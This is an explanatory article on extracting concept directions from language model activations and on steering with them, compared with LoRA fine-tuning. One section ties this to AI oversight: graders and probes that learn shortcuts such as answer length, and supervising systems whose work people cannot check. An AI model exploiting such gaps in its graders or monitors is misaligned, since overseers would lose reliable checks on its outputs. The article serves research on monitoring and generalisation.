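# Finding concept directions in language model activations, and how they compare with fine-tuning

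## What are concept directions and fine-tuning?

A concept direction is a vector, a list of numbers, that represents how a language model's internal state differs between text that has some property and text that lacks it. The property might be that a statement is true, or that an answer follows its instruction. People can use the vector to detect the property in new text, or add it to the model's internal state while the model runs to push the output towards the property. Fine-tuning serves the same purposes by continuing the model's training on chosen examples, which changes its weights, the stored numbers that determine how it computes. Both methods start from examples, so it matters how well each works on examples of a different kind.

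### One sentence through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of fixed length. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave models from Meta's LLaMA-2 family a set of statements, including the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada." That sentence is about eight tokens long, including the full stop, and the model with 13 billion weights represents each token as a vector of 5,120 numbers.

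These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 40 of them in that model. A layer does not replace a token's vector. It adds to it, in two steps. The attention step computes its addition from the vectors at this token and at earlier ones, which is how information about "Chicago" gets to the end of the sentence. The second step, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each token's vector by itself. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified, a vector h goes through a layer like this:

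m = h + Attn(h)

new h = m + MLP(m)

The running vector is called the residual stream. Since every step is an addition, the vector after layer 15 is the token's starting vector plus everything the attention and MLP steps have added so far. The formulas omit some rescaling between steps. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a probability for each possible next token.

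An activation here means the vector at one layer for one token. Our short sentence produces about 320 of them in the residual stream of a 40-layer model, so anyone looking for a concept has to decide which ones to examine. To choose, Marks and Tegmark gave the model two labelled statements followed by the Chicago sentence without its label, so that the model had to supply TRUE or FALSE. They ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which makes the statement true, and saved the activations. Then they copied these into the Chicago run one at a time and recorded how far each one moved the output towards TRUE.

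Copied activations affected the model's verdict in three places, which were the city's name, the end of the statement, and the end of the whole prompt, just before the model produced its label. The activations at the end of the statement looked most promising, because the statement is complete there and changing them changes the verdict. Marks and Tegmark supposed that these activations represent the statement's truth, and for the 13-billion-weight model they went on to study the activation at the full stop in layer 15.

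### The linear representation hypothesis

Nothing in the residual stream singles out individual coordinates of the vector, so there is little reason to expect each concept to have its own coordinate, even though that would be simpler than a direction. Barez and colleagues explain that one could rotate the whole space and keep the same computation. Researchers who have examined individual neurons in language models have often found one neuron responding to several unrelated things.

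According to the linear representation hypothesis, many concepts correspond to directions, each usually spread over many coordinates. The idea is older than transformers. In 2013 researchers noticed that in some language models the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if one gender vector separated both pairs. The pattern was less consistent than this famous example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in an early test and under 30% in a larger one.

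The strong version of the hypothesis is that all the concepts a network uses are directions, and the weak version is that some are. The strong version looks false. Lee and colleagues survey cases where researchers found other shapes: days of the week and months of the year lie on circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and numbers in two-digit addition lie on a spiral in several models. The weak version has a lot of support, with directions reported for sentiment, truthfulness, refusal, and the latitude and longitude of places. But it is hard to see what would refute it, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample is not one of the concepts that are directions.

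Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim to name a model, a layer, a concept and a set of data. The choice of concept, for example, can change the result. Researchers studying a model trained on moves from the board game Othello fitted probes, small classifiers that read a concept from activations. They first trained the probes to tell black discs from white, and accuracy was only 62 to 75%. When they instead trained them to tell whether a disc belonged to the player to move or to the opponent, accuracy reached 99%. The activations did encode the board in linear form, but relative to the player to move.

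Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right. "Truth is a direction" is best read as an empirical claim about a particular model, layer and set of sentences. The hypothesis alone does not determine how far that claim applies beyond those sentences.

### Reading and steering

Here, v is a direction and h is an activation. The simplest way to get v is to subtract the average activation of examples without the concept from the average activation of examples with it. We can then use v in two ways.

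Reading computes a score:

score = v·h

The dot product v·h multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. A high score means the activation h lies far along the direction v, and a threshold turns the score into a yes or no. Computing the score doesn't change how the model runs.

Steering changes the activation:

h′ = h + αv

Here α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes away from the concept. The remaining layers then compute with h′ in place of h. In *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023) had LLaMA-2 7B continue a story about a boy out kicking a football. Without steering, the model had the boy announce that he would turn professional. When they added a vector derived from fantasy stories at layer 25, scaled to three times its length, the boy reported a strange creature in the garden,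 which turned out to be a magical fairy.

Substituting h′ into the score formula gives v·h + α|v|², where |v| is the length of v, so steering with a positive α always raises the score. This holds for any nonzero vector, including a random one, so a higher score doesn't show that the later layers respond. Lee and colleagues distinguish two claims: that a concept can be read from a representation, and that the model uses that representation to produce its output. A successful probe supports only the first. Testing the second requires an intervention, such as steering. Even a successful intervention leaves some doubt about the mechanism, because the added vector may disturb several concepts at once.

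*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points out that a vector used to read a concept from activations and a vector added to them to steer the model are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers. Suppose we change coordinates so that the first number in every activation doubles. A steering vector must then double its first number to have the same effect, while a reading vector must halve its first number to give the same score. A list of numbers that works for both uses in one coordinate system may therefore not work for both in another. Doubling the length of a steering vector also doubles the amount added to the activations, whereas doubling a reading vector only rescales the scores, which can be offset by moving the threshold. A direction that reads a concept well may therefore steer badly,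 or the reverse, so evidence about one use should not count as evidence about the other.

### What fine-tuning changes

Full fine-tuning starts from the trained model and adjusts all its weights by gradient descent, making many small changes that each make the wanted outputs a little more probable. For a large model, this takes a lot of computation, and the resulting weights are awkward to store. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, so each new task would require storing another 175 billion numbers.

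Their alternative, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the original weights frozen. For a weight matrix W it learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

W becomes W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, which the user picks and keeps small. For an input x, the adapted layer gives Wx + BAx, with BAx scaled by a constant. Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA starts at zero. After training, the user can add the scaled BA to W, and the model then runs as fast as the original.

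Hu and colleagues hypothesized that the change a new task requires in a weight matrix is much simpler than the matrix itself, and their results support this fairly well. LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on most of their tests. They adapted two of the four attention matrices in each layer of GPT-3 at rank 4, which cut the saved file for a task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

Each attention matrix in LLaMA-2 7B is 4,096 by 4,096, so full fine-tuning adjusts 16,777,216 numbers per matrix. At rank 8, B and A have 32,768 numbers each, so LoRA trains 65,536, or 1/256 as many. A concept direction in the same model's residual stream has 4,096 numbers, a sixteenth as many as LoRA trains for one matrix. The gap is wider in practice because people rarely adapt only one matrix. With two matrices in each of 32 layers, LoRA trains about 4.2 million numbers, roughly a thousand times as many as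 there are in one direction.

Steering and LoRA also differ in how they respond to the input. Steering with a fixed v and α adds the same vector for every input, whereas LoRA's correction BAx depends on x. At rank 1, B is a single column b and A is a single row a, so the correction is (a·x)b, where a·x determines how much of b is added. Even the smallest LoRA can therefore learn to act on some inputs and leave others alone, which one constant vector cannot do. This flexibility also gives LoRA more ways to fit accidental features of the training examples.

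### Familiar and unfamiliar data

One such accident is length. *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of how training carries over to new kinds of data. Its experiments used reward models, which grade answers. To make a reward model, the researchers took the language model LLaMA-30B and replaced the part that predicts the next token with a new layer that outputs a single score. The difference between the scores of two answers to the same instruction gives a probability that one is better than the other.

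In one of their tests, they fitted the grader on pairs in which the better answer was always the shorter one (the source data), then tested it on pairs in which the better answer was always the longer one (the target data). This test is out-of-distribution because the target data differ from the source data in a systematic way. An in-distribution test would have used new pairs in which the better answer was still the shorter one.

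A grader that had learned only to prefer the shorter item in each pair would get every source pair right and every target pair wrong. A grader that had learned the intended concept would also get the source pairs right, so in-distribution testing could not distinguish them. Length here is a confounded feature, meaning that it goes along with the concept in the source data but not in the target data.

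Such a shortcut can persist even when some training examples contradict it. Clymer and colleagues mixed some target examples into the 650 they used for fine-tuning with LoRA. For many of their shifts between datasets, six examples were enough to change the outcome completely. For the length shift, the grader kept relying on length even when a tenth of the examples contradicted it. By the end of training it fitted its data almost perfectly, and they suggest that it may have memorised the exceptions rather than unlearning the rule.

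### Why oversight depends on the comparison

The mistake does little harm with short and long answers, since a person can read both and see which is better. It is more worrying when people cannot judge the work. Clymer and colleagues contrast a request for a healthy grocery list, which anyone can check, with a request for sweeping advances in AI safety research, where even experts might not be able to tell a good answer from a persuasive bad one. Developers may then have reliable labels only for the easy cases. They can fit a grader or a probe on those and hope that the concept it has learned still holds on the hard ones. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) calls this approach easy-to-hard generalisation and lists it among the current proposals for supervising systems that surpass their supervisors.

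The length example shows that this hope can be met only if whatever the method has picked up stays tied to the real concept when the data change. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) states much the same condition for training AI systems on a checkable stand-in for a task that is hard to supervise. The stand-in and the true task have to remain tightly coupled from training through to deployment.

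Researchers can't directly measure how well a method works on cases that nobody can label, so they use shifts between source and target data where both have labels. They fit each method on the source data alone, then test it on the target. Clymer and colleagues compare this to testing aircraft parts in a wind tunnel. They acknowledge that the comparison is limited because a model could score well on all of their tasks by imitating human judgement, and a method that works for that reason may not work where human judgement fails.

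## How is a concept direction computed from examples?

All the methods in such a test start from the same activations, which the model produces when it processes the source examples. Difference of means is the simplest method, and working through it by hand makes the others easier to follow.

### Four activations by hand

Suppose we want a direction for truth. We collect true and false statements, run each through the model, and save the activation at one layer and one token, say the full stop. Here are four invented activations, with two entries each instead of thousands:

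| Statement | True? | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | yes | (5, 5) |
| Lima is in Peru. | yes | (3, 1) |
| Paris is in Japan. | no | (2, 4) |
| Lima is in Norway. | no | (0, 2) |

The true statements average (4, 3) and the false ones (1, 3). Writing μ⁺ and μ⁻ for the two averages, the direction is

v = μ⁺ − μ⁻ = (4, 3) − (1, 3) = (3, 0)

The second entry of these activations mostly reflects the city, and is high for Paris and low for Lima. It cancels out in v because each city appears once on each side.

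The score v·h is 15 and 9 for the true statements and 6 and 0 for the false ones, so a threshold of 7.5, halfway between the two average scores, sorts all four correctly. Steering with v moves "Paris is in Japan" from (2, 4) to (5, 4), close to "Paris is in France". The subtraction doesn't determine how much of v to add, so one tries several strengths on examples left out of the averages and keeps the one that works best.

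Suppose instead that we had collected only a true statement about Paris and a false one about Lima. Then v = (5, 5) − (0, 2) = (5, 3), which mixes the difference in city with the difference in truth, and nothing in the calculation would reveal the mistake.

Real datasets can have the same problem in a less obvious form. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of methods for detecting and steering concepts. For each concept, it computes a difference of means, which it calls DiffMean, from 72 responses with the concept and 72 without. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses with the concept, while the Gemma model under study wrote the others, using a separately drawn set of instructions. Each direction may therefore include some of the difference between the two models' writing.

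### Choosing what to subtract

The usual way to keep the city out of v is to build matched pairs. Each pair i has one text with the concept, xᵢ⁺, and one without, xᵢ⁻, and the direction is the average difference over N pairs:

v = (1/N) Σ (h(xᵢ⁺) − h(xᵢ⁻))

This is the same vector as before, because an average of differences equals the difference of the averages. The result is also the same whichever true statement we pair with whichever false one. Matching by city gives the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), while matching crosswise gives (5, 3) and (1, −3). Both pairs average to (3, 0). Pairing by city still improves the data, because whoever collects the statements has to include the same cities among the true and the false ones.

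In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Rimsky and colleagues match the examples in each pair about as closely as possible. Each prompt contains a question and two answer options, marked A and B. One copy of the prompt ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other copy ends with the other letter, so the two differ by a single token. They take the difference between the two copies' activations at that letter. The answer that shows the behaviour has to be A about as often as B, or v will partly be a direction for one of the letters. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) uses the same extraction method and notes that there is no evidence in the literature that other ways of combining the pairs work better.

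An earlier method, from *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), used one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". With only one pair, there is no averaging to reduce differences unrelated to the concept, so they all stay in the vector.

Matched prompts are still the standard method, and building them takes work. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) automates this for directions that push a model from one word to another. For "bank" and "treasury", it builds two lists of clues. Both lists include clues that fit either word, such as "money" and "finance". The remaining clues differ, such as "teller" for a bank and "bonds" for a treasury, and the subtraction should pick up these differences.

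Some concepts have no obvious opposite. It's hard to say what the counterpart of a fantasy story would be, for instance. Jorgensen and colleagues subtract the average over general text instead, which they call mean-centring:

v = μ_target − μ_general

The subtraction is needed because a model's activations are centered on a point away from zero. Jorgensen and colleagues write each activation as the sum of some amount of the concept, an offset common to all text, and noise particular to the example. Averaging many examples cancels the noise but keeps the offset. In our example, the average activation for true statements is (4, 3). Steering with that vector would add 3 to the second entry, even though true and false statements have the same average there.

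They showed how much the offset can matter by listing the tokens that best matched each vector in GPT-2 XL. Without centring, the vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sports all gave the same five words, including "unthinkable", "enormous" and "fateful". With centring, the fantasy vector gave "enchanted" and "mystical", and the science fiction vector gave "interstellar". They also tried to trigger six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, by adding a vector at layer 15 of GPT-J. Accuracy was 45.7% with centring and 29.2% without. Centring did not improve accuracy at some other layers, and the size of the offset at a layer did not predict the gain there, which weakens the explanation that centring helps by removing the offset. Mean-centring also has a drawback, because anything that sets the target examples apart from general text ends up in v. A fantasy vector may therefore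 partly be a vector for stories.

The comparison can also take place inside a sentence. Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, wanted directions for counting, spatial relations and other visual concepts, which they then used in models that take images. They wrote sentences about each concept, marked the one word in each that expresses it (the anchor), and computed

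v = average h at the anchor words − average h at other words of the same sentences

They call this mean shift. Both averages come from the same sentences, so the topic largely cancels, but differences in the kind of word may not. If the anchors are words like "left" and "under" and the rest are mostly nouns and verbs, v will probably contain some information about prepositions.

### Using the spread as well as the averages

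All of these variants use nothing but averages. Linear discriminant analysis, which the statistician R. A. Fisher published in 1936, also takes account of how the activations spread around them:

v = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the entries vary, and vary together, after we subtract the class average from each activation. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ, a step called whitening, gives less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons other than the concept.

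In our example, Σ has the rows (1, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5), and the result is proportional to (5, −3). The true statements score 10 and 12 and the false ones −2 and −6. These scores separate the two groups much more cleanly than the uncorrected scores of 15 and 9 against 6 and 0, because the negative second entry corrects for the city. The correction relies on new data having the same spread as the old, and Marks and Tegmark apply it only when they test on data like the training data. For activations of 5,120 numbers, Σ has about 13 million distinct entries. A few hundred examples cannot determine them, and the matrix then has no inverse unless one adjusts it first.

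Logistic regression is the most common way to train a probe. It turns an activation into a probability that the concept is present,

p(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

and adjusts the weight vector w and the number b to minimise

−Σ [y log p(h) + (1 − y) log(1 − p(h))]

where y is 1 for examples with the concept and 0 for the rest. The direction is w. When some w separates the two classes perfectly, which is easy with few examples and thousands of dimensions, training without further constraints turns w towards the direction that leaves the widest gap between them.

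For our four activations, that direction is (2, −1). Both true statements score 5, and the false ones score 0 and −2. Only the activations at the edge of the gap between true and false affect this direction. If we moved "Lima is in Norway" from (0, 2) to (−4, 10), logistic regression would still find the same direction, but the difference of means would change from (3, 0) to (5, −4). A few extreme examples can therefore distort a difference of means, and a few borderline or mislabelled ones can distort a probe.

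Marks and Tegmark consider the tilt from (3, 0) to (2, −1) a flaw when the aim is to find how the model represents truth. Logistic regression tilts away from any feature whose direction overlaps with the truth direction, even if the feature is uncorrelated with truth in the data. They prove that, with unlimited data and the same spread in both classes, logistic regression gives the same direction as linear discriminant analysis.

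The tilt affects steering. Suppose we add just enough of w to the average false statement's activation to give it the same probe score as the average true statement. That takes 1.2w, or (2.4, −1.2), and moves the activation from (1, 3) to (3.4, 1.8), while the average true statement is at (4, 3). Steering has raised the probe score as intended, but it has also moved the activation towards Lima.

### Methods that need fewer labels

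Linear artificial tomography takes differences between pairs of activations and finds the line along which these differences vary most, their first principal component. In Wu and colleagues' version, the pairs are random and each difference has length one:

δ = (hᵢ − hⱼ) / |hᵢ − hⱼ|

v = first principal component of the δ

In a related version, each pair has one example with the concept and one without, and a coin toss determines which to subtract from which. This random order keeps principal component analysis from removing the direction we want. The analysis starts by subtracting the average of the differences, which would be exactly the difference of means if we always subtracted in the same order.

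How we pair the examples does matter here. In our example with random flips, matching by city gives the direction (1, 0), while matching crosswise gives about (1, 0.7), which mixes in the city. The method finds whatever varies most between the members of a pair, which is the concept only if the pairs hold other things fixed.

Contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced, also uses pairs but doesn't need to know which member is which. Each pair has two statements with opposite truth values, such as a statement and its negation. A probe gives them probabilities p₁ and p₂ of being true, and training minimises

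(p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The squared term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The other term keeps the probe from assigning a probability of one half to every statement. Neither term depends on truth itself, so any property that belongs to only one member of each pair satisfies the formula equally well. The formula also doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so someone has to check. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary for the same reason.

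Sparse autoencoders move most of the work to an earlier stage. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(h) dᵢ, with fᵢ(h) = φ(eᵢ·h + cᵢ)

The function φ sets weak responses to zero. Each entry i in the dictionary, usually called a feature, has one vector eᵢ for reading and a different vector dᵢ for steering. Training a dictionary takes a lot of compute, but researchers can download trained ones and then only have to pick a feature.

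Wu and colleagues picked features using descriptions written by another language model. They also tried picking the feature that best separated their labelled examples, which improved reading but not steering. Gan and colleagues took the features that responded most strongly at their anchor words, had OpenAI's o3-mini discard the irrelevant ones, and averaged the rest. All these procedures depend on the dictionary having a good feature for the concept.

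### Methods that fit something more complicated

A direction can also come out of a curved function. Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregate and conquer*, use recursive feature machines, which work as follows:

1. Fit a function f that predicts the label of an activation from its similarity to each training activation. The similarity of x and z is exp(−√((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)) / L), where L sets how quickly it falls with distance. The matrix M starts as the identity, so that all directions count equally.
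2. At each of the n training activations, compute the gradient ∇f, which points in the direction that raises the prediction fastest. Replace M with the average (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ.
3. Fit f again. Differences along the influential directions now count for more. Repeat a few times.

The concept direction is the top eigenvector of M, roughly the direction that most affects the prediction. Beaglehole and colleagues compute one for every layer and steer the model by adding all of them at every token. They also fitted a direction to graded labels instead of yes-or-no ones, using the star ratings of Amazon reviews. They got the model to write lukewarm reviews as well as glowing and scathing ones by varying the direction's strength.

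Recursive feature machines got the best ratings from GPT-4o for steering models to translate programs from Python to JavaScript. Linear and logistic regression also beat the difference of means, but principal component analysis did not produce one valid translation. All the methods did about equally well at steering models between human languages.

For reading, they used benchmarks of hallucination, text in which a model makes things up. With Llama-3.1-8B and the single best layer, logistic regression detected hallucinated answers to questions with 92.8% accuracy and the recursive feature machine with 91.6%. When they applied the same directions to hallucinations in general, logistic regression fell to 71.0% and the recursive feature machine to 82.0%. Another method scored 67.3% on that test while catching almost no hallucinations, so 71.0% is a weak result. The recursive feature machine,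 the more complicated method, therefore helped only on the unfamiliar data. They didn't test the difference of means for reading, so we don't know how accurate it would have been.

The same four researchers published *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* in *Science* in 2026. One of their next steps is to adapt the steering to specific inputs, according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*.

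All the directions so far are extracted: they come from stored activations, and nobody optimises what the model writes. A trained vector does come from such optimisation. The simplest kind is a vector w that we add at every token and adjust by gradient descent to make the example responses more probable:

maximise Σ log P(next token of the response), with h replaced by h + w

This is ordinary fine-tuning, except that only w is trained. It needs examples of the wanted output but no examples without the concept.

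Wu and colleagues' rank-1 representation fine-tuning, or ReFT-r1, trains one vector to read and steer at once. At each token i it computes a score aᵢ = max(0, hᵢ·w). It then averages the k highest scores in the text, adds that multiple of w to every activation, and minimises

−Σ log P(next token of the response) + λ Σ |aᵢ| over the tokens outside the top k

The penalty, weighted by λ, pushes the scores towards zero on tokens that have little to do with the concept. The amount added during training therefore depends on the text. At test time, however, Wu and colleagues steer with a fixed strength, as they do with the difference of means.

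The table compares the methods by what they need and what can throw them off.

| Method | Labels needed | Optimisation needed | Most sensitive to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | Concept present or absent | None | Any average difference between the two sets; extreme examples |
| Mean-centring | Examples of the concept, plus general text | None | Whatever sets the examples apart from general text |
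| Token-level mean shift | Marked anchor words | None | The kind of word marked |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Concept present or absent | None, but a large matrix to invert | Errors in the estimated spread |
| Logistic regression | Concept present or absent | A quick fit on activations | Examples near the boundary |
| Linear artificial tomography | Few or none, to settle the sign | One principal component | Whatever varies most between pair members |
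| Contrast-consistent search | Opposite pairs, without knowing which is true | A fit on activations | Any property that differs within every pair |
| Recursive feature machine | Yes or no, or grades | Several fits on activations | Kernel settings and number of rounds |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | Few or none, to pick the feature | Expensive, but only once | What the dictionary contains |
| Trained vector | Example responses | Gradient descent through the model | Accidents of the example responses |

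### The first comparisons with probes and fine-tuning

The difference of means owes much of its popularity as a steering method to *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), in which Li, Patel and colleagues named it mass mean shift. They did not work on the residual stream. An attention step consists of many heads that run in parallel, and LLaMA-7B has 1,024 of them in its 32 layers. Li and colleagues trained a probe on each head to tell true answers from false ones and kept the heads whose probes were most accurate. As the model wrote its answer, they added

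ασv

to the output of each of those heads. Here v has length one, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along v, and all the heads share the same strength α. The probes thus chose where to steer, which left open whether the probe's own weight vector was also the best direction to steer in.

The directions were tested on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Each score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model gains nothing by declining to answer. The difference of means scored highest, at about 42%, followed by the probe weights at about 35% and contrast-consistent search at about 33%. A random direction scored about 31%, hardly better than the unmodified model.

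Li and colleagues also compared their method with supervised fine-tuning, giving each about 5% of the benchmark's questions. Steering scored about 44% and fine-tuning about 36%. The fine-tuned model gave almost as many truthful answers, but fewer of its answers were informative. This comparison is weak evidence, because 5% of TruthfulQA is only about 40 questions, which is very little for fine-tuning, and putting a few worked examples in the prompt beat both methods, scoring about 50%. The advantage over probe weights seems firmer, because that comparison changed only the direction and kept the same data, heads and way of intervening.

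Marks and Tegmark found the same advantage on a different task. They computed directions from statements about cities and added them while the model judged statements about Spanish words. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13, although both classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-weight model, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55.

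Another of their results makes the 0.77 harder to interpret. They took a difference of means between texts with likely and unlikely endings, none of which stated facts, and this direction scored 0.70 in the smaller model. True statements about Spanish words are usually also likely ones, so steering with a likelihood direction can have much of the same effect as steering with a truth direction. We therefore can't tell which of the two we have found from a strong steering effect on one set of statements.

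### Choosing the token, layer and strength

All of these methods leave some choices to the user, such as which token to read activations from. That choice depends on where the model has gathered the relevant information. Marks and Tegmark used the full stop at the end of each statement because activations at the final word sometimes differed mainly by the word itself, so that statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true. Wu and colleagues average over all the tokens of a text. The vector can also be added at different tokens from those it was computed from. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* takes its vectors from the answer letter and adds them at every token after the prompt.

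Most researchers choose a layer by trying several. Gan and colleagues tried 16 layers in the middle of each model. Beaglehole and colleagues mostly avoid the choice by steering at every layer, and to read a concept from the activations, they train a second predictor that combines the scores from all layers.

The effect of a strength α depends on the length of the vector it multiplies. Gan and colleagues did not rescale their difference of means, and tried strengths from 0.1 to 1. For vectors of length one, they needed strengths of 10 to 60 in one family of models and 0.2 to 1.2 in another, whose activations are much shorter. Marks and Tegmark avoided a search by scaling each direction so that adding it once gives the average false statement the probe score of the average true one, as we did with 1.2w. People who do search are usually balancing how strongly the concept appears in responses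 against how well the responses follow instructions. Wu and colleagues found that a higher strength always made responses follow instructions less well. In the earlier layers, too high a strength also made the concept appear less in the responses.

Searching for the best layer and strength can make a useless method look good if the final test uses the same questions as the search. Suppose a search covers 16 layers and six strengths, for a total of 96 settings, and none of them affects a model that answers 75% of questions correctly. On 150 questions, chance alone moves the measured accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points either way. If the 96 results were independent, the best of them would on average be almost nine points too high. The real inflation would be smaller because all the settings are tested on the same questions, but the apparent improvement still couldn't be reproduced on new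 ones.

The remedy is to choose settings on one set of examples and report the score on another. Gan and colleagues searched on 500 to 600 questions and tested on 150 others. For each concept, Wu and colleagues used five instructions to choose among 14 strengths, then scored the chosen strength on five other instructions. This removes the inflation, but five instructions are often too few to identify the best strength, so the steering methods may score somewhat below their potential. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) is stricter. It fixes the direction, layer, token and strength before testing on any new answer format, and compares the results with those from random vectors of the same length.

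To test how a method copes with unfamiliar data, it isn't enough to choose the layer on a separate set of labelled questions if those questions come from the target data. That choice uses target labels, even though the direction itself comes only from the source data. For a fair comparison, fine-tuning would need the same help, for instance in choosing its rank or when to stop training. Gan and colleagues kept the same layer and strength for five new datasets, but used 25 or 50 examples from each to decide whether to steer the text tokens, the image tokens or both. This was a small choice among three options, but it means the test was not entirely on unfamiliar data.

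## Why might a difference of means carry over to new data better than fine-tuning?

Two arguments suggest that a difference of means might carry over better than fine-tuning, but neither covers the whole comparison. Marks and Tegmark argue that training a classifier on activations gives a direction that tilts away from the concept, while the difference of means stays aligned with it. Their argument doesn't involve fine-tuning. Other researchers, working first with image models, argue that fine-tuning damages features that its training examples don't use. This argument applies to any method that leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it favours a trained classifier as much as a difference of means.

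### Why a trained classifier tilts

Suppose each activation has two entries and depends on two features. Truth lies along (1, 0), and a second feature, perhaps how familiar the topic is, lies along (0.6, 0.8):

h = c(1, 0) + f(0.6, 0.8)

Here c is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The amount f of the second feature is unrelated to truth, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 in both classes. The class means are therefore (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and their difference, (2, 0), points exactly along the truth direction.

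This is the right vector to add to a false statement, but it is mediocre at telling the classes apart. Its score is

(2, 0)·h = 2c + 1.2f

The two features are not at right angles, so familiarity affects the score for truth. Marks and Tegmark call this interference. If f follows a bell curve, a threshold of zero sorts only about 80% of the statements correctly. The direction (0.8, −0.6) is at right angles to the second feature, so its score is 0.8c whatever f is, and it sorts every statement correctly. Logistic regression minimises sorting errors, so it tends towards (0.8, −0.6). Overlap between features is probably common in real models, because a model that represents more features than it has dimensions can't keep them all at right angles.

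Linear discriminant analysis makes the size of the tilt easy to calculate. We first split the difference of means into a part along the second feature and a part at right angles to it:

(2, 0) = 1.2(0.6, 0.8) + 1.6(0.8, −0.6)

The method divides each part by the variance in its direction. The variance along the second feature is 4. If noise adds a variance of 0.01 at right angles to that feature, the result is 0.3(0.6, 0.8) + 160(0.8, −0.6), which points in almost the same direction as (0.8, −0.6).

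Marks and Tegmark also use rescaling to prove that logistic regression finds the same direction. They assume that both classes are normally distributed, and multiply every activation by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is again the covariance matrix. The rescaled activations spread equally in all directions, so the best direction for a classifier is the difference between the rescaled averages, with no tilt. Converting that direction back to the original coordinates restores the tilt.

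The tilt matters when we steer. The classifier gives the average true statement a score of 0.8 and the average false one −0.8, so we have to add 1.6 times (0.8, −0.6) to the false one to close the gap. In terms of the two features, that vector is

(1.28, −0.96) = 2(1, 0) − 1.2(0.6, 0.8)

The classifier's direction shifts truth by 2, as intended, but also shifts a second feature by −1.2. The difference of means shifts truth by the same amount and leaves the second feature unchanged. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) makes the same point about an idealised case in which the two members of every pair differ by one constant vector. The average difference recovers that vector exactly, while a classifier's direction can deviate from it, especially with few examples.

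### When the second feature goes along with the concept

So far the second feature had the same average in both classes. Suppose instead that it is a confounded feature. In the source data f averages 1.5 among true statements and −1.5 among false ones, and in the target data these averages swap. The difference of means on the source data is now

2(1, 0) + 3(0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 2.4)

and its score works out to 3.8c + 4.2f. This sorts about 89% of the source statements correctly. In the target data, however, the average true statement scores −2.5 and the average false one 2.5, so accuracy falls to about 38%, which is worse than guessing. The tilted classifier still scores every statement 0.8c and gets them all right.

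The classifier succeeds here because f varies within each class. Some true source statements have a low f and some false ones have a high f, so the classifier learns not to rely on the second feature. If f were 1.5 for every true source statement and −1.5 for every false one, apart from a little noise equal in all directions, the classifier would also learn (3.8, 2.4), and both methods would get nearly every target statement wrong. The length test in GENIES is close to this case, because the better source answer was always the shorter one.

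Interference gives no general reason to prefer the difference of means for reading. A tilt lowers accuracy when the spread of the second feature changes between source and target, but restores it when the second feature's link to the concept reverses. The case for using the difference of means to steer is stronger. Adding (3.8, 2.4) shifts truth by 2 in the right direction, even on target data where reading truth with the same vector gives reversed answers. But it also shifts the second feature by 3, a larger side effect than the tilted vector has. The clean result in the first example depended on a balanced dataset.

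### What happened with real statements

Marks and Tegmark built their datasets with this problem in mind. Each dataset followed a fixed template about cities and their countries, Spanish words and their English meanings, or comparisons between numbers from fifty-one to ninety-nine. The obvious confounded feature is likelihood, which had a correlation of 0.85 with truth among the statements about cities. Among the negated statements the correlation was −0.63, because a language model still assigns a high probability to "France" after "The city of Paris is not in".

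They fitted probes to LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, using either one dataset at a time or a dataset together with its opposite, such as "larger than" and "smaller than". They then tested the probes on all the others, including three less tidy collections of claims from earlier research. Because they centred the data and fixed the threshold at zero, these tests evaluate only each probe's direction.

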